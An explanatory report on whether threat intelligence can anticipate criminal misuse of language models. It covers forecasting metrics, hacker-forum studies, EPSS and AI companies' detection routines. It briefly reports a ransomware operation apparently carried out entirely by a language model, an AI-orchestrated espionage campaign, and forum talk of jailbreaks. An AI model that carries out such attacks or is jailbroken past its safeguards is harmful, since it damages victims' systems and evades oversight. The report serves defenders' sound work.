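# Can cyber threat intelligence anticipate how malicious users will misuse language models?

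## Threat intelligence and what counts as anticipating misuse

Cyber threat intelligence is the practice of gathering and analysing evidence about attackers and their methods so that defenders can decide how to respond. Its working routine comes from military intelligence, and many government departments and private companies have teams that do it. AI companies now have teams too, which study people who misuse language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write malicious software, break into networks, run scams or spread propaganda. These teams publish a good deal about the misuse they catch. It is less clear how well their methods can anticipate misuse, because nearly everything they study has already happened.

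The question matters most before a company releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still watch how people use it, ban accounts and tighten its filters after launch. It loses all of these controls with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls such releases irreversible and argues that developers have to reason about attackers in advance but routinely leave their assumptions about those attackers unstated.

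A test can show that a model is able to write code that triggers a security flaw, but not who will use that code or why. A maintainer checking a repair may ask for the same code as an intruder planning a break-in. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a paper on measuring this overlap, proposes that companies assess it as a condition of public release. To judge what a release would change, a company also needs some idea of who will use the model, for what purpose, and how soon.

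### The intelligence cycle

Threat intelligence teams work in a loop. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019), a handbook for departments setting up a team, divides the loop into direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Jongman (2023), writing for the security firm Mandiant, adds that what the team disseminates shapes the next round of direction.

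Suppose an AI company's head of safeguards must decide whether a coding model needs tighter limits before launch. She asks her analysts whether ransomware gangs, who encrypt victims' files and demand payment, use language models to write their software. Her question is an intelligence requirement. It directs the rest of the work, which is why the UK handbook treats direction as the most important step. To answer it, the analysts collect the company's own logs, security firms' reports, samples of malicious code and posts on criminal forums. Much of this is duplicate or irrelevant, so they filter it before analysing it. Some UK departments never managed to get the volume of technical data under control. From what remains, the analysts reach a judgement, perhaps that two gangs use models to fix bugs in code they already had. The head of safeguards then tightens one filter, leaves another unchanged,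 and asks a narrower question.

Getting the judgement to her in time is difficult. *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018), by the US intelligence and national security association INSA, describes a warning that arrives after the attack as "news". In the survey behind the report, 54% of respondents named slow sharing as an obstacle to passing on warnings, and the same percentage said that people didn't know where or with whom to share them.

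The loop serves readers with quite different needs, and the UK handbook sorts its products into levels accordingly:

- Tactical intelligence goes to the people watching the network. It consists mostly of technical traces that they can block or search for today.
- Operational intelligence describes particular attackers and how they work, so that security managers can put effort where an attack is likely and investigators can make sense of one.
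- Strategic intelligence goes to senior management, usually as prose, and informs decisions about risk and resources.

Whether to release a model is a strategic decision. A list of hostile internet addresses is little help with it, however accurate the list.

### Three phishing emails

A case from 2009 shows what threat intelligence is made from and how far ahead it can anticipate attacks. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) reconstructs three phishing emails sent to staff at the defence company Lockheed Martin, each meant to trick the reader into opening a malicious attachment.

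On 3 March, five employees received an email that appeared to come from a staff member at an aerospace institute. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had acknowledged but not yet fixed, and it carried a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder in later. The next day, another email from the same sender exploited the same flaw and carried the same backdoor, but came through a different internet address. The email of 23 March looked unrelated, with a new sender, new recipients, the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft acknowledged that flaw ten days later and fixed it on 12 May.

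The defenders stopped it anyway. The attackers had sent it through the internet address they used on 4 March and packed the old backdoor inside.

Hutchins and colleagues sorted the traces by the seven steps of what they called the kill chain. An intruder has to complete the steps in order, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

| Phase | What the attacker does | 3 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
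| Reconnaissance | Picks targets and gathers material | Five recipients; a PDF copied from the institute's website | New recipients; a slide show about celebrities |
| Weaponisation | Hides malicious code in a document | Simple encryption | Same encryption, new key |
| Delivery | Sends the document | First sender and internet address | New sender; internet address already seen on 4 March |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the code | Known Acrobat flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
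| Installation | Plants a backdoor | Backdoor | Same backdoor |
| Command and control | Directs the backdoor from a server | One server | Same server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data | Never reached | Never reached |

The internet address and the backdoor's file fingerprint are indicators, technical traces that point to a known threat. Software can search for them in seconds, but they are useful only until the attacker changes them. The method, sending a malicious document to a chosen person, is a technique, and it stayed the same through every change the attackers made that month.

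ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists such techniques and groups them by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal. In ATT&CK's terms, the emails used the technique of phishing to serve the tactic of initial access. The specific PDF and its encryption were a procedure, one group's way of carrying out the technique. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) place the catalogue a level below the kill chain. They find the kill chain useful for describing the broad course of an attack but too coarse to show individual actions or match them to defences.

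The defenders showed only modest foresight in March 2009, expecting that the same group would come back and reuse its tools. Hutchins and colleagues give an economic reason for this expectation, which is that repeat attackers can't afford to rebuild everything each time. Nobody at Lockheed Martin foresaw the PowerPoint flaw, and a group that had also changed its address and backdoor might well have got through. Hutchins and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their own method, and they don't say how often the method failed.

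Zhang criticises the kill chain and ATT&CK for being built around behaviour already observed. That is mostly right. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* names public threat intelligence and incident reports as ATT&CK's main source, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of known incidents never become public. They also include techniques from security research that attackers seem likely to adopt, so a small part of ATT&CK is forward-looking. *Cybersecurity in practice*, a critical history of the kill chain, argues that ready-made categories shape what defenders recognise as a threat. An analyst who files every case of AI misuse under an existing category will tend to conclude that AI misuse is nothing new.

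### The cycle inside an AI company

An AI company has an advantage that Lockheed Martin lacked, since the offender does part of the work on the company's own computers. The routine on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, from the developer of Claude, makes use of this:

1. **Detect.** Automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources point to suspicious activity on Claude.
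2. **Investigate.** Analysts work out what the user was doing and by what methods.
3. **Attribute.** Where the evidence allows, they establish who is behind it.
4. **Disrupt.** The company bans the accounts.
5. **Strengthen.** It uses the findings to improve its policies, its product safeguards and its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag or block requests.

A further step is to share the findings with governments, partners and the public where relevant.

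In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic reports that it supplements its own records by paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked login details and for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts threat intelligence in the same team as policy, enforcement and engineering, which in principle should help the company act on findings quickly. After studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers and widened its other automatic detection. In the cases behind Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cover seven areas of harm, the company stopped the activity, adjusted its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate.

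Anthropic's sequence begins with activity that somebody has noticed, rather than with a decision-maker's question as in the UK handbook's cycle. Anthropic may also set its analysts questions, but the published steps describe a response. The forward-looking step is strengthening, which relies on much the same assumption as Lockheed Martin's approach, that the next offender will resemble the last.

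Still, an AI company can respond early from the victim's point of view. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, observes that defenders typically detect an attack in its later phases and reconstruct the earlier ones afterwards. An attacker who asks a chatbot to research a target or write a backdoor is still in the first two phases of the kill chain. The target usually can't see these phases, but the AI company sometimes can, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

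### Detection, spread and foresight

"Anticipating misuse" can mean several things, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at the others.

The least ambitious is detecting misuse that is already under way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed an espionage operation by a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Catching an operation in progress can spare later victims, but it involves no forecast because the misuse has already begun.

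A second meaning is expecting observed misuse to spread to other offenders, targets or models. Much of threat intelligence works this way. Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, call the field predominantly reactive, meaning that analysts study an attack on one organisation to protect the next. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that offenders mostly used language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages, and rarely attempted novel attacks. If most misuse is like this, a good record of familiar methods would cover most of it. However, the reports contain only what the companies caught and chose to publish, and a novel attack is presumably easier to miss.

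Analysts can also estimate roughly when misuse might spread. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap persists, defenders who see misuse that depends on a closed model's newest abilities have about that long before offenders can attempt it on open-weight models without a company monitoring them.

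Foreseeing misuse that nobody has seen yet is a different task, and INSA's framework describes one way to attempt it: imagine a scenario, list the signs that would appear if it were coming true, and watch for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly recommends that its members trace the steps of a possible attack, find the ones that currently hold attackers back, and ask whether a model would remove them. Both methods require someone to think of the scenario first. The UK handbook passes on the sensible advice to keep a category for emerging threats that fit nowhere else and revisit it regularly, but this doesn't help anyone know what to watch for while the category is empty.

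### Lead time, precision and recall

Lead time measures how early a warning came:

lead time = date of first harm − date of usable warning

Here, a positive result means that somebody had time to act. Other definitions can make a late warning look early. IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) introduced a research programme in which teams would compete to forecast cyberattacks. IARPA used "lead time" for the gap between a warning and the first report of the incident, and "utility time" for the gap between the warning and the attack itself. In its worked example, an attack happens on 4 August and is first reported on 10 August, so a warning on 8 August would have two days of lead time even though the attack had already happened. IARPA also scored probabilities, using the formula 1 − (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability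 and *o* is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Warning sent | Stated probability | Probability score | Days before the report | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 0.25 | 0.44 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 August | 0.40 | 0.64 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 August | 0.75 | 0.94 | 4 | −2 |

The warning of 6 August had the best probability score and named the target most precisely. It came four days before the report but two days after the attack, so it was useless for prevention, and IARPA recorded its utility time as zero. Paladini and colleagues measure the gap between a threat's first mention on a hacker forum and its first mention in a security report. Their measure needs the same care, because the harm may occur at any time between the two mentions.

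The word "usable" is important in the definition. Paladini and colleagues mention DarkComet, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, which its developer was sharing on a hacker forum in 2008. In 2012 it emerged that the Syrian government was using it to spy on activists. A forum reader in 2008 could have known that the tool existed, but not who would use it or against whom, so this hardly counts as four years' warning. "First harm" also needs a precise definition, because a ban that comes after one victim and before fifty others has a negative lead time for the first and a positive one for the rest.

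Early warnings are of little use if most of them are wrong, or if most attacks arrive without one. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, and recall is the share of harmful events that a warning preceded. Suppose a team issues 20 warnings in a year and 8 come true, while 16 harmful campaigns take place, including the 8 it warned about. Its precision is 8/20, or 0.4, and its recall is 8/16, or 0.5. The team could raise its recall by warning about everything, but its precision would fall. For the last phase of its programme, IARPA aimed for recall of 0.8 and precision above 0.9, with warnings arriving on average three days before the attack.

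Both measures are harder to apply to AI misuse. Recall requires a count of all harmful events, including those that nobody discovered or published and those that involved a model on a private machine. Recall measured only against known cases will probably be too high. If a company acts on a warning and the offender gives up, the warning looks false, which lowers measured precision.

Neither can be calculated unless the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. IARPA required each warning to carry a date and a probability, and to describe the type of attack, the attacker, the target and the expected time as far as the team could. If nothing happened within seven days, the event counted as not having occurred. Forecasts of AI misuse need longer periods, but they should be just as specific. "Criminals will make growing use of AI" can hardly turn out wrong. An invented example of a testable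 forecast is that between January and June 2027, a person with no history of writing malicious software will use a public model to build ransomware that locks at least one organisation's files. If the forecast left out the type of actor, an attack by a state's professional programmers would count, although it would not show whether the model helps novices. Zhang's proposed attributes, which include technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time, are a way to make the actor type checkable. If the forecast left out the act, a well-translated phishing email would count, and if it left out the period, it could never be shown to have failed.

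Hindsight can easily make an observation look like a more specific warning than it was. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI drew attention to offenders who were starting to research the use of language models for penetration testing, the probing of systems for ways in. About a year later came JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. OpenAI had observed interest in a method, which did not show whether or when such an operation would follow.

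## The record of early warning before language models

Researchers have used two main methods to measure how well threat intelligence anticipates ordinary cyberattacks. Some search old posts on hacker forums, where offenders trade tools and advice, to see whether threats appeared there before security firms reported them. Others predict which software flaws attackers will use in the coming weeks and then count how often they were right. The forum record covers more years, but only the second group makes forecasts without knowing the outcome.

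### Names on hacker forums

Paladini and colleagues compared 88,323,254 posts from 34 English-language forums with 75,433 news articles and security reports from 16 sources. Both collections run from January 2002 to April 2023.

Most forum posts are about video games, sport and other topics irrelevant to defenders, so the researchers trained a classifier on 1,200 labelled posts to pick out those about security. It selected nearly two million posts. The researchers then used DarkBERT, a language model adapted to this kind of text, to mark the names of malicious programs, attackers and flaws. In a test on forum sentences, 82% of the names it marked were correct, and it found 85% of the names present. Finally, they searched for each name in the collection of reports and calculated its latency, the time from its first mention on a forum to its first mention in a report.

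Of the names, 64.69% appeared on a forum first. Some of these matches had nothing to do with security, so Paladini and colleagues repeated the count with a dictionary of known malware and attackers, compiled by threat intelligence staff at an Italian telecommunications company. Of the 1,554 names that matched it, 62.77% appeared on a forum first.

Whether forums or reports picked up a threat first varied by case. Agent Tesla, a program for controlling other people's computers, appeared on a forum in 2014, and forum users discussed it for three years before the first report on it. The Angler exploit kit, which criminals used to infect computers, appeared in reports in early 2014 and on forums only from 2015. EternalBlue, an attack tool that hackers leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, appeared in both at about the same time. Paladini and colleagues found no mention on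 the forums of the flaw EternalBlue used until the WannaCry ransomware attack made that flaw a public concern.

The forums' advantage shrank over time. For names that first appeared on a forum in each year up to 2012, the median latency was between four and nearly nine years. It then fell steadily and turned negative in 2016. The mean latency fell from 167 days in 2015 to minus 160 days in 2016.

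Paladini and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because police attention drove users away, conversations moved to messaging apps such as Telegram, and security firms got better at watching. The larger investments they mention date from 2019, so they can't explain a decline that began in 2012. Migration is more plausible. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, also say that useful intelligence is increasingly rare in open forums because offenders have moved to private spaces. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *Crime VIP*, report that one closed Russian-English forum, which admits people by invitation or for a fee, has had a steady 5,000 to 7,500 posts a month since about 2019. Because the forum is closed and about 72% of its posts are in Russian, a study of open English forums would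 miss nearly all of this activity.

Part of the decline is probably an artefact of the dates, though. A name first posted in 2006 had about 17 years to turn up in a report before the data ended, while one first posted in 2022 had 16 months at most. Even if report dates had nothing to do with forum dates and fell evenly across the whole period, the median latency would be about plus six years for names first posted in 2006 and about minus six years for names first posted in 2018. Real reports don't fall evenly, and the forums may well have lost value too. But this kind of comparison would show a steep decline whether or not they had, and it also makes the forums' early years look better than they were.

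A name also has many more chances to appear first on the forums, because posts there outnumber reports by between a hundred and a thousand to one in a typical month.

### Whether an analyst could have used the mention

In 2011, a forum user advertised a free program called xRAT as an "Amazing RAT" (remote access trojan). Spies later used it, and published histories of the program begin in 2014. Paladini and colleagues argue that defenders could have known about it three years earlier.

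As with DarkComet, analysts could have known only that the tool existed. To treat the post as a warning, an analyst in 2011 would have had to pick xRAT from all the other tools on offer, most of which never became significant threats. Paladini and colleagues extracted more than 55,000 names from the forums, and fewer than 3 in 100 matched the dictionary of known threats. The dictionary is incomplete, so more of the names probably mattered. Even so, an analyst who warned about every new name would almost certainly have been wrong most of the time.

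The 64.69% figure covers only names that appear in both collections, so it is neither the precision nor the recall of a warning system. It leaves out names that forum users discussed but nobody ever reported, which is where the false alarms would be, and threats that never reached a forum. To measure precision and recall, researchers would have to take only the data available up to some past date, list the names that looked dangerous on that day, and compare that list with the threats that followed.

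The best example of early warning from the forums is DroidJack, malware that its seller announced in 2014. Attackers used it against customers of Polish banks a few months later. A defender who took the announcement seriously would have had time to prepare, but would not have known that Polish banks would be the target.

Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *Cream Skimming the Underground*, tried to separate serious threads from idle ones automatically. Experts labelled threads from Hackforums, a large English-language forum, that mentioned specific software flaws. Each label marked a thread as a demonstration, a working attack tool or actual use in attacks, and a classifier learned to reproduce the labels with precision and recall above 0.99. These scores measure how well the classifier sorts threads, not how well it predicts attacks. They may also be too high, because the researchers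 describe duplicating examples of the less common labels before setting aside the test data. If they worked in that order, copies of the same thread could have ended up in both the training and test data.

The threads also gave little advance notice, because defenders could usually have read about a flaw first in the US government's vulnerability database. The median post came 132 days after the database published the flaw, according to the paper's summary statistics, though the paper's text also gives a figure of 69 days.

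Early warning also faces considerable practical obstacles. Schröer, Canevascini and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of the Web*, filtered about ten million forum posts and chat messages and 120,000 darknet websites, and judged 20% of the items relevant to threat intelligence. Most of the relevant material wasn't technical. On forums and chat channels, the most common topic was the sale of accounts and subscriptions. Closed forums may hold better material, but they are slow to read. Mischinger and colleagues had only one account on the forum they studied and had to browse at a human pace to avoid a ban, so copying the forum took them five years. An analyst who wanted only the newest posts could go faster, but the need to avoid a ban would still limit how much of the forum she could watch.

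### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Companies can't fix every software flaw at once. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed about 15% of its open flaws in a month, so it helps to know which ones attackers are likely to use. Early attempts to predict this used what people wrote online. In 2015 Sabottke and colleagues used Twitter posts to infer which flaws attackers were exploiting, and in 2018 Tavabi and colleagues applied language processing to dark-web discussions for a similar purpose.

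The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the most thoroughly measured successor. It comes from FIRST, an international association of security teams. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the maker of the software, the number of published references to it and recent mentions on Twitter. Published attack code contributes most to the scores, and hacker forums aren't among the sources.

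Jacobs and colleagues used data from sensors that four security organisations run around the world to find out which flaws people had tried to exploit. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded 6.4 million attempts, counting at most one per flaw per day. These attempts involved 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

For the main test, the researchers trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December, and counted attempts to exploit them over the next 30 days. They compared the model with its earlier versions, with the standard severity score (CVSS) that many companies use to decide what to fix first, and with the catalogue of known exploited flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes.

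| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all flaws chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity of 9.7 or above | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| CISA catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| EPSS version 1 | 2.9% | 43% | 31.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | 4% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Version 3 flagged about 6,700 flaws. Attackers tried to exploit about 5,300 of them that month, along with about 2,500 that the model had missed. Lowering the cut-off from a probability of 0.36 to 0.088 raised recall to 82% but doubled the number of flaws to fix. Reaching the same recall with severity scores would have meant fixing 58% of all published flaws.

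The probabilities were also fairly accurate. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162. This score is the average of (*o* − *p*)², the quantity that IARPA subtracted from 1, so lower is better. The score is low partly because attackers tried to exploit only about 4% of flaws that month. Giving every flaw a probability of 0.04 would already have scored about 0.04.

These are good results, and they have continued to improve. Empirical Security, which released version 5, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 4 scored 0.514 on a ranking measure in May 2026 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025.

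### Old flaws and new ones

The test counts any attempt within the 30 days, including attempts on flaws that attackers have been using for years. Over the 78 months of data, attackers tried an average of about 157 flaws a month for the first time. In December 2022 alone, they tried nearly 8,000 flaws, old and new. The monthly average is rough because some sensors started later than others, but it implies that perhaps 2% of December's flaws were new to attackers. A model that caught every old flaw could therefore reach a recall of 98% without giving early warning of any new one.

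The published precision and recall don't separate the two groups. Other evidence suggests that the new flaws are much harder to predict. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on testing flaws with AI agents, cites analyses by Parla and by Gordeychik, who found that EPSS scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered the CISA catalogue. *Ties at the Top* (2026) tests severity scores and EPSS on future additions to the catalogue and leaves out flaws already on it. This is a fairer test of foresight.

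Measuring a warning against the date CISA lists a flaw can make a late warning look early, because, as *Ties at the Top* points out, that date doesn't show when exploitation began. CISA's staff also update the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days, and *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) puts the resulting delay for weekend discoveries at two to three days. A score that jumps the day before a listing may therefore come after the first attack, as in IARPA's example of a warning that arrived two days late.

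Most of the sensors detect only attacks for which someone has already written a rule, and they mainly watch computers that face the public internet. They rarely pick up attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment. They also don't distinguish criminals from researchers testing a flaw, although Jacobs and colleagues don't think researchers account for much of the activity. The meaning of a score also depends on what the sensors cover. *EPSS*, Empirical Security's analysis of version 4, found that the number of flaws above a given score had changed, probably because the new training data included malware activity.

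Outsiders can check the scores against events, but they can't check how the model produces them because FIRST doesn't release the model or its underlying data, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, warns that the organisations donating the data could stop doing so or start charging for it.

### Why flaws are predictable

EPSS works as well as it does largely because the events it predicts are clearly defined. Every published flaw has an identifier in a public list called CVE, so forecasters, sensor operators and companies in different countries can all refer to the same flaw. The outcome is also definite, since sensors either detect an attempt to exploit the flaw within 30 days or do not.

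Attackers also try to exploit thousands of flaws every month, so the developers can soon see whether a change to the model has helped. A team that forecasts one rare event a year would need decades to learn as much from its mistakes. Version 1 used 16 facts about each flaw to predict whether it would be exploited within a year. Users complained that a year was too long for deciding what to fix next, so version 2 shortened the period to 30 days. Version 3 added more data on actual attacks.

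EPSS also doesn't predict who will attack, whom they will attack or whether they will succeed, which are the hardest questions in threat intelligence. A hospital and a bakery get the same score for the same flaw. Once working attack code is public, many people can use it with little effort, and EPSS only needs to estimate whether at least one of them will.

### Victims missing from commercial reports

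Forecasts about attackers and victims have to rely on a different record, much of it reports that security firms choose to publish. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examines how often commercial reports covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities. It draws on 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres.

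Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made them the main subject. Eight tracked commercial spyware used against particular targets. Over the same period, Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. The commercial reports covered three operations in Egypt but no other attacks on civil society in Africa or South America, while independent researchers documented twelve in five African countries alone.

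Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to marketing, because firms publish these reports free of charge to win customers for paid intelligence and protection. A report is good advertising if it covers an unusual method, a prominent victim or a famous attacker. Attacks on activists often don't meet the first two criteria, because poorly defended targets don't require clever methods and small charities can't afford expensive security products. The researchers base these criteria on public statements by people in the industry, earlier research and one formal interview, so the firms' motive is less certain than the gap in reporting.

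The pattern also holds for individual hacking groups. APT28, which US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 of the commercial reports, and 15 of these (26%) mentioned civil society. Yet the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society. Another group, Tropic Trooper, attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. None of the five commercial reports on it mentioned activists, even though one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces.

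The comparison has limits because independent centres look for attacks on civil society, so their reports are no more representative than the commercial ones. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the paper's case studies. The correct share is unknown, but 13% is probably too low. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft figures in which charities and think tanks were the second most frequent targets of state-sponsored attackers in 2023. The figures also show that a large firm can detect these attacks and report them when it chooses to.

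An analyst who learned about APT28 only from commercial reports would expect it to target ministries and defence companies, and would be surprised when it targeted a journalist. This selective reporting affects the forum research too, because Paladini and colleagues date a threat's public appearance by reports from security firms and news outlets. If attackers use a tool only against activists, it may appear in those reports late, which makes the forum look far ahead, or never, which removes the tool from the comparison.

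### Whether misuse of language models is similar

Some misuse of language models is probably common enough to forecast, as EPSS forecasts attacks on software flaws. A company could use its logs to predict how many accounts it will ban next month for writing phishing emails, and then check the prediction. But most of the other conditions are missing. No public list gives each kind of misuse an identifier, so one company may count a single campaign where another counts forty banned accounts. The count also depends on how much misuse the company detects. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, and a better classifier would have raised that number even if offenders had done nothing differently. This problem is milder for EPSS because its sensors belong to several organisations, and one may catch what another misses.

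The harm is also harder to observe. Provider logs may contain a user's request for ransomware code, but evidence that anyone lost files to it would be in the victim's or the police's records, if it comes to light at all.

EPSS is trained on about a year of past attacks, so its forecasts rely on next month being much the same. That is usually a safe assumption for old flaws, but it is weakest just after a more capable language model is released, when a company most wants to know what offenders will do. This record suggests that threat intelligence should be reasonably good at forecasting that familiar misuse will continue, and roughly how much of it there will be. The first serious case of a new kind of misuse is more like a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, and EPSS scores for such flaws were often low or missing until attacks had begun.

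## What criminal forums reveal about language-model misuse

Criminal forums might reveal a new kind of misuse earlier than records of attacks do, because people there ask questions, show off experiments and advertise tools. But the forums gave analysts few usable warnings about ordinary malware. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, several research groups have searched forums for talk about AI.

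### Turning posts into evidence

Analysts first need access to a forum. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor, by copying its public pages without opening an account. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covered forums that vet or invite their members. Its data came from Flare, a threat intelligence company that employs Paquette and collects about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces.

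Software can copy all this, but nobody can read it, so researchers have to cut it down.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues | Sundriyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Forums that anyone can join | 21 forums, some of them closed | Nine fraud-related communities on Dread |
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | January to July 2025 | February 2018 to January 2026 |
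| Starting material | 97,895 threads | 12,707 threads | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments |
| Method of selection | Keywords, then three kinds of sample | AI search, then a check of each summary | 32 search expressions |
| What remained | 3,203 threads, plus 575 from 2026 | 163 conversations | 1,102 posts and comments |

Many of the 97,895 threads that Hughes and colleagues searched probably aren't about language models, because the search words included "model" and "prompt" as well as "GPT" and "Claude", and a single matching post brought in its whole thread.

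Filtering forum threads for relevance can remove real misuse. Dupont and colleagues typed a question about malicious uses of AI into Flare's search tool, read AI-written summaries of the results and kept about 1.3% of the threads. They left out threads about making sexual images, including images of real people without their consent, because these seemed peripheral to their question. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. In their sample, a seller was already offering fake nude images of any woman for a dollar each in the second quarter of 2023, an offer that Dupont and colleagues' filter would have excluded.

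Flare's tools also translate posts from Russian, Chinese, Arabic and other languages. Slang is harder to translate, and Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed threads because of it. They cite a test in which Flare's system had an average accuracy of 96% and a precision of 90%. Neither figure measures recall, so the number of relevant threads the search missed is unknown.

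An experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows that people still have to read the posts. They used a small open-weight model to find threads about vibe coding, or writing software by describing it to a model in plain language. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but its classifications of their content, such as whether AI had helped someone past an obstacle, were almost always wrong. The selected threads were also unusually long and detailed, and would have given a misleading picture on their own. Random samples showed that other uses of language models were far more common.

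Hughes and colleagues conclude that such tools mostly find what the researcher already knows to ask for. That is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, which should detect threats nobody has thought of.

### Spam and scams before malware

In November 2023, the security firm Sophos published *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, an early survey of four forums. On two, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies. Users of the more professional forums mostly discussed what AI might do in the future, while those on the lower-end forums shared malware they had generated with it. None of that malware looked novel or sophisticated.

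Sophos repeated the exercise a year later for *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. A few users had begun using language models for spam and for gathering public information about people and companies. Sophos found no evidence of anyone using them to develop new malware or exploits.

Dupont and colleagues describe forum users as being at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. The most common theme, at 24.4% of the material they coded, was the use of mainstream products such as ChatGPT for crime, and about half of that concerned jailbreaks. Another 17.6% consisted of worries, mainly that AI was overrated. Users described chatbots that help callers rehearse scams, suggest arguments to call-centre staff during calls, or vary the wording of spam to get past filters. They had much less success with malware, because models kept producing faulty code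 that only an experienced programmer could fix.

In the threads that Hughes and colleagues read, people mostly used language models for old schemes. They mass-produced blogs to earn advertising money, sold machine-written e-books, and ran social media bots and romance scams. These schemes still took a lot of manual work and typically brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Skilled programmers said that chatbots saved them time, often in their legal day jobs. Beginners got little from chatbots and did better with ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw.

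So researchers who studied different forums with different methods found much the same order, with spam and fraud ahead of malware. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont predicted that scammers would continue to benefit sooner than malware writers, though he called this a "very uncertain assessment". He reasoned that scam profits are easier to reach and that companies have more AI defences than individuals do. The forums seem to have shown the direction of misuse among ordinary offenders, though this was easy to predict, since a program that writes fluent text is obviously useful for spam.

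Hughes and colleagues' data originally ended in December 2025, and their university's announcement of the results was titled *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. But when they extended the data to 10 July 2026, they found that forum users had started adopting Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers in January. Most used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful. Users who finished a project often found they couldn't make money from it.

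There was a hint of this in the earlier data, where mentions of Claude had been growing steadily, but the rapid rise came only in early 2026, at about the same time as in the software industry. Someone who followed the industry would have seen it coming just as early. Hughes and colleagues also expect new criminal markets if ordinary companies succeed in automating whole jobs with AI agents. If they are right, legal adoption may be a better early sign of criminal use than anything on the forums.

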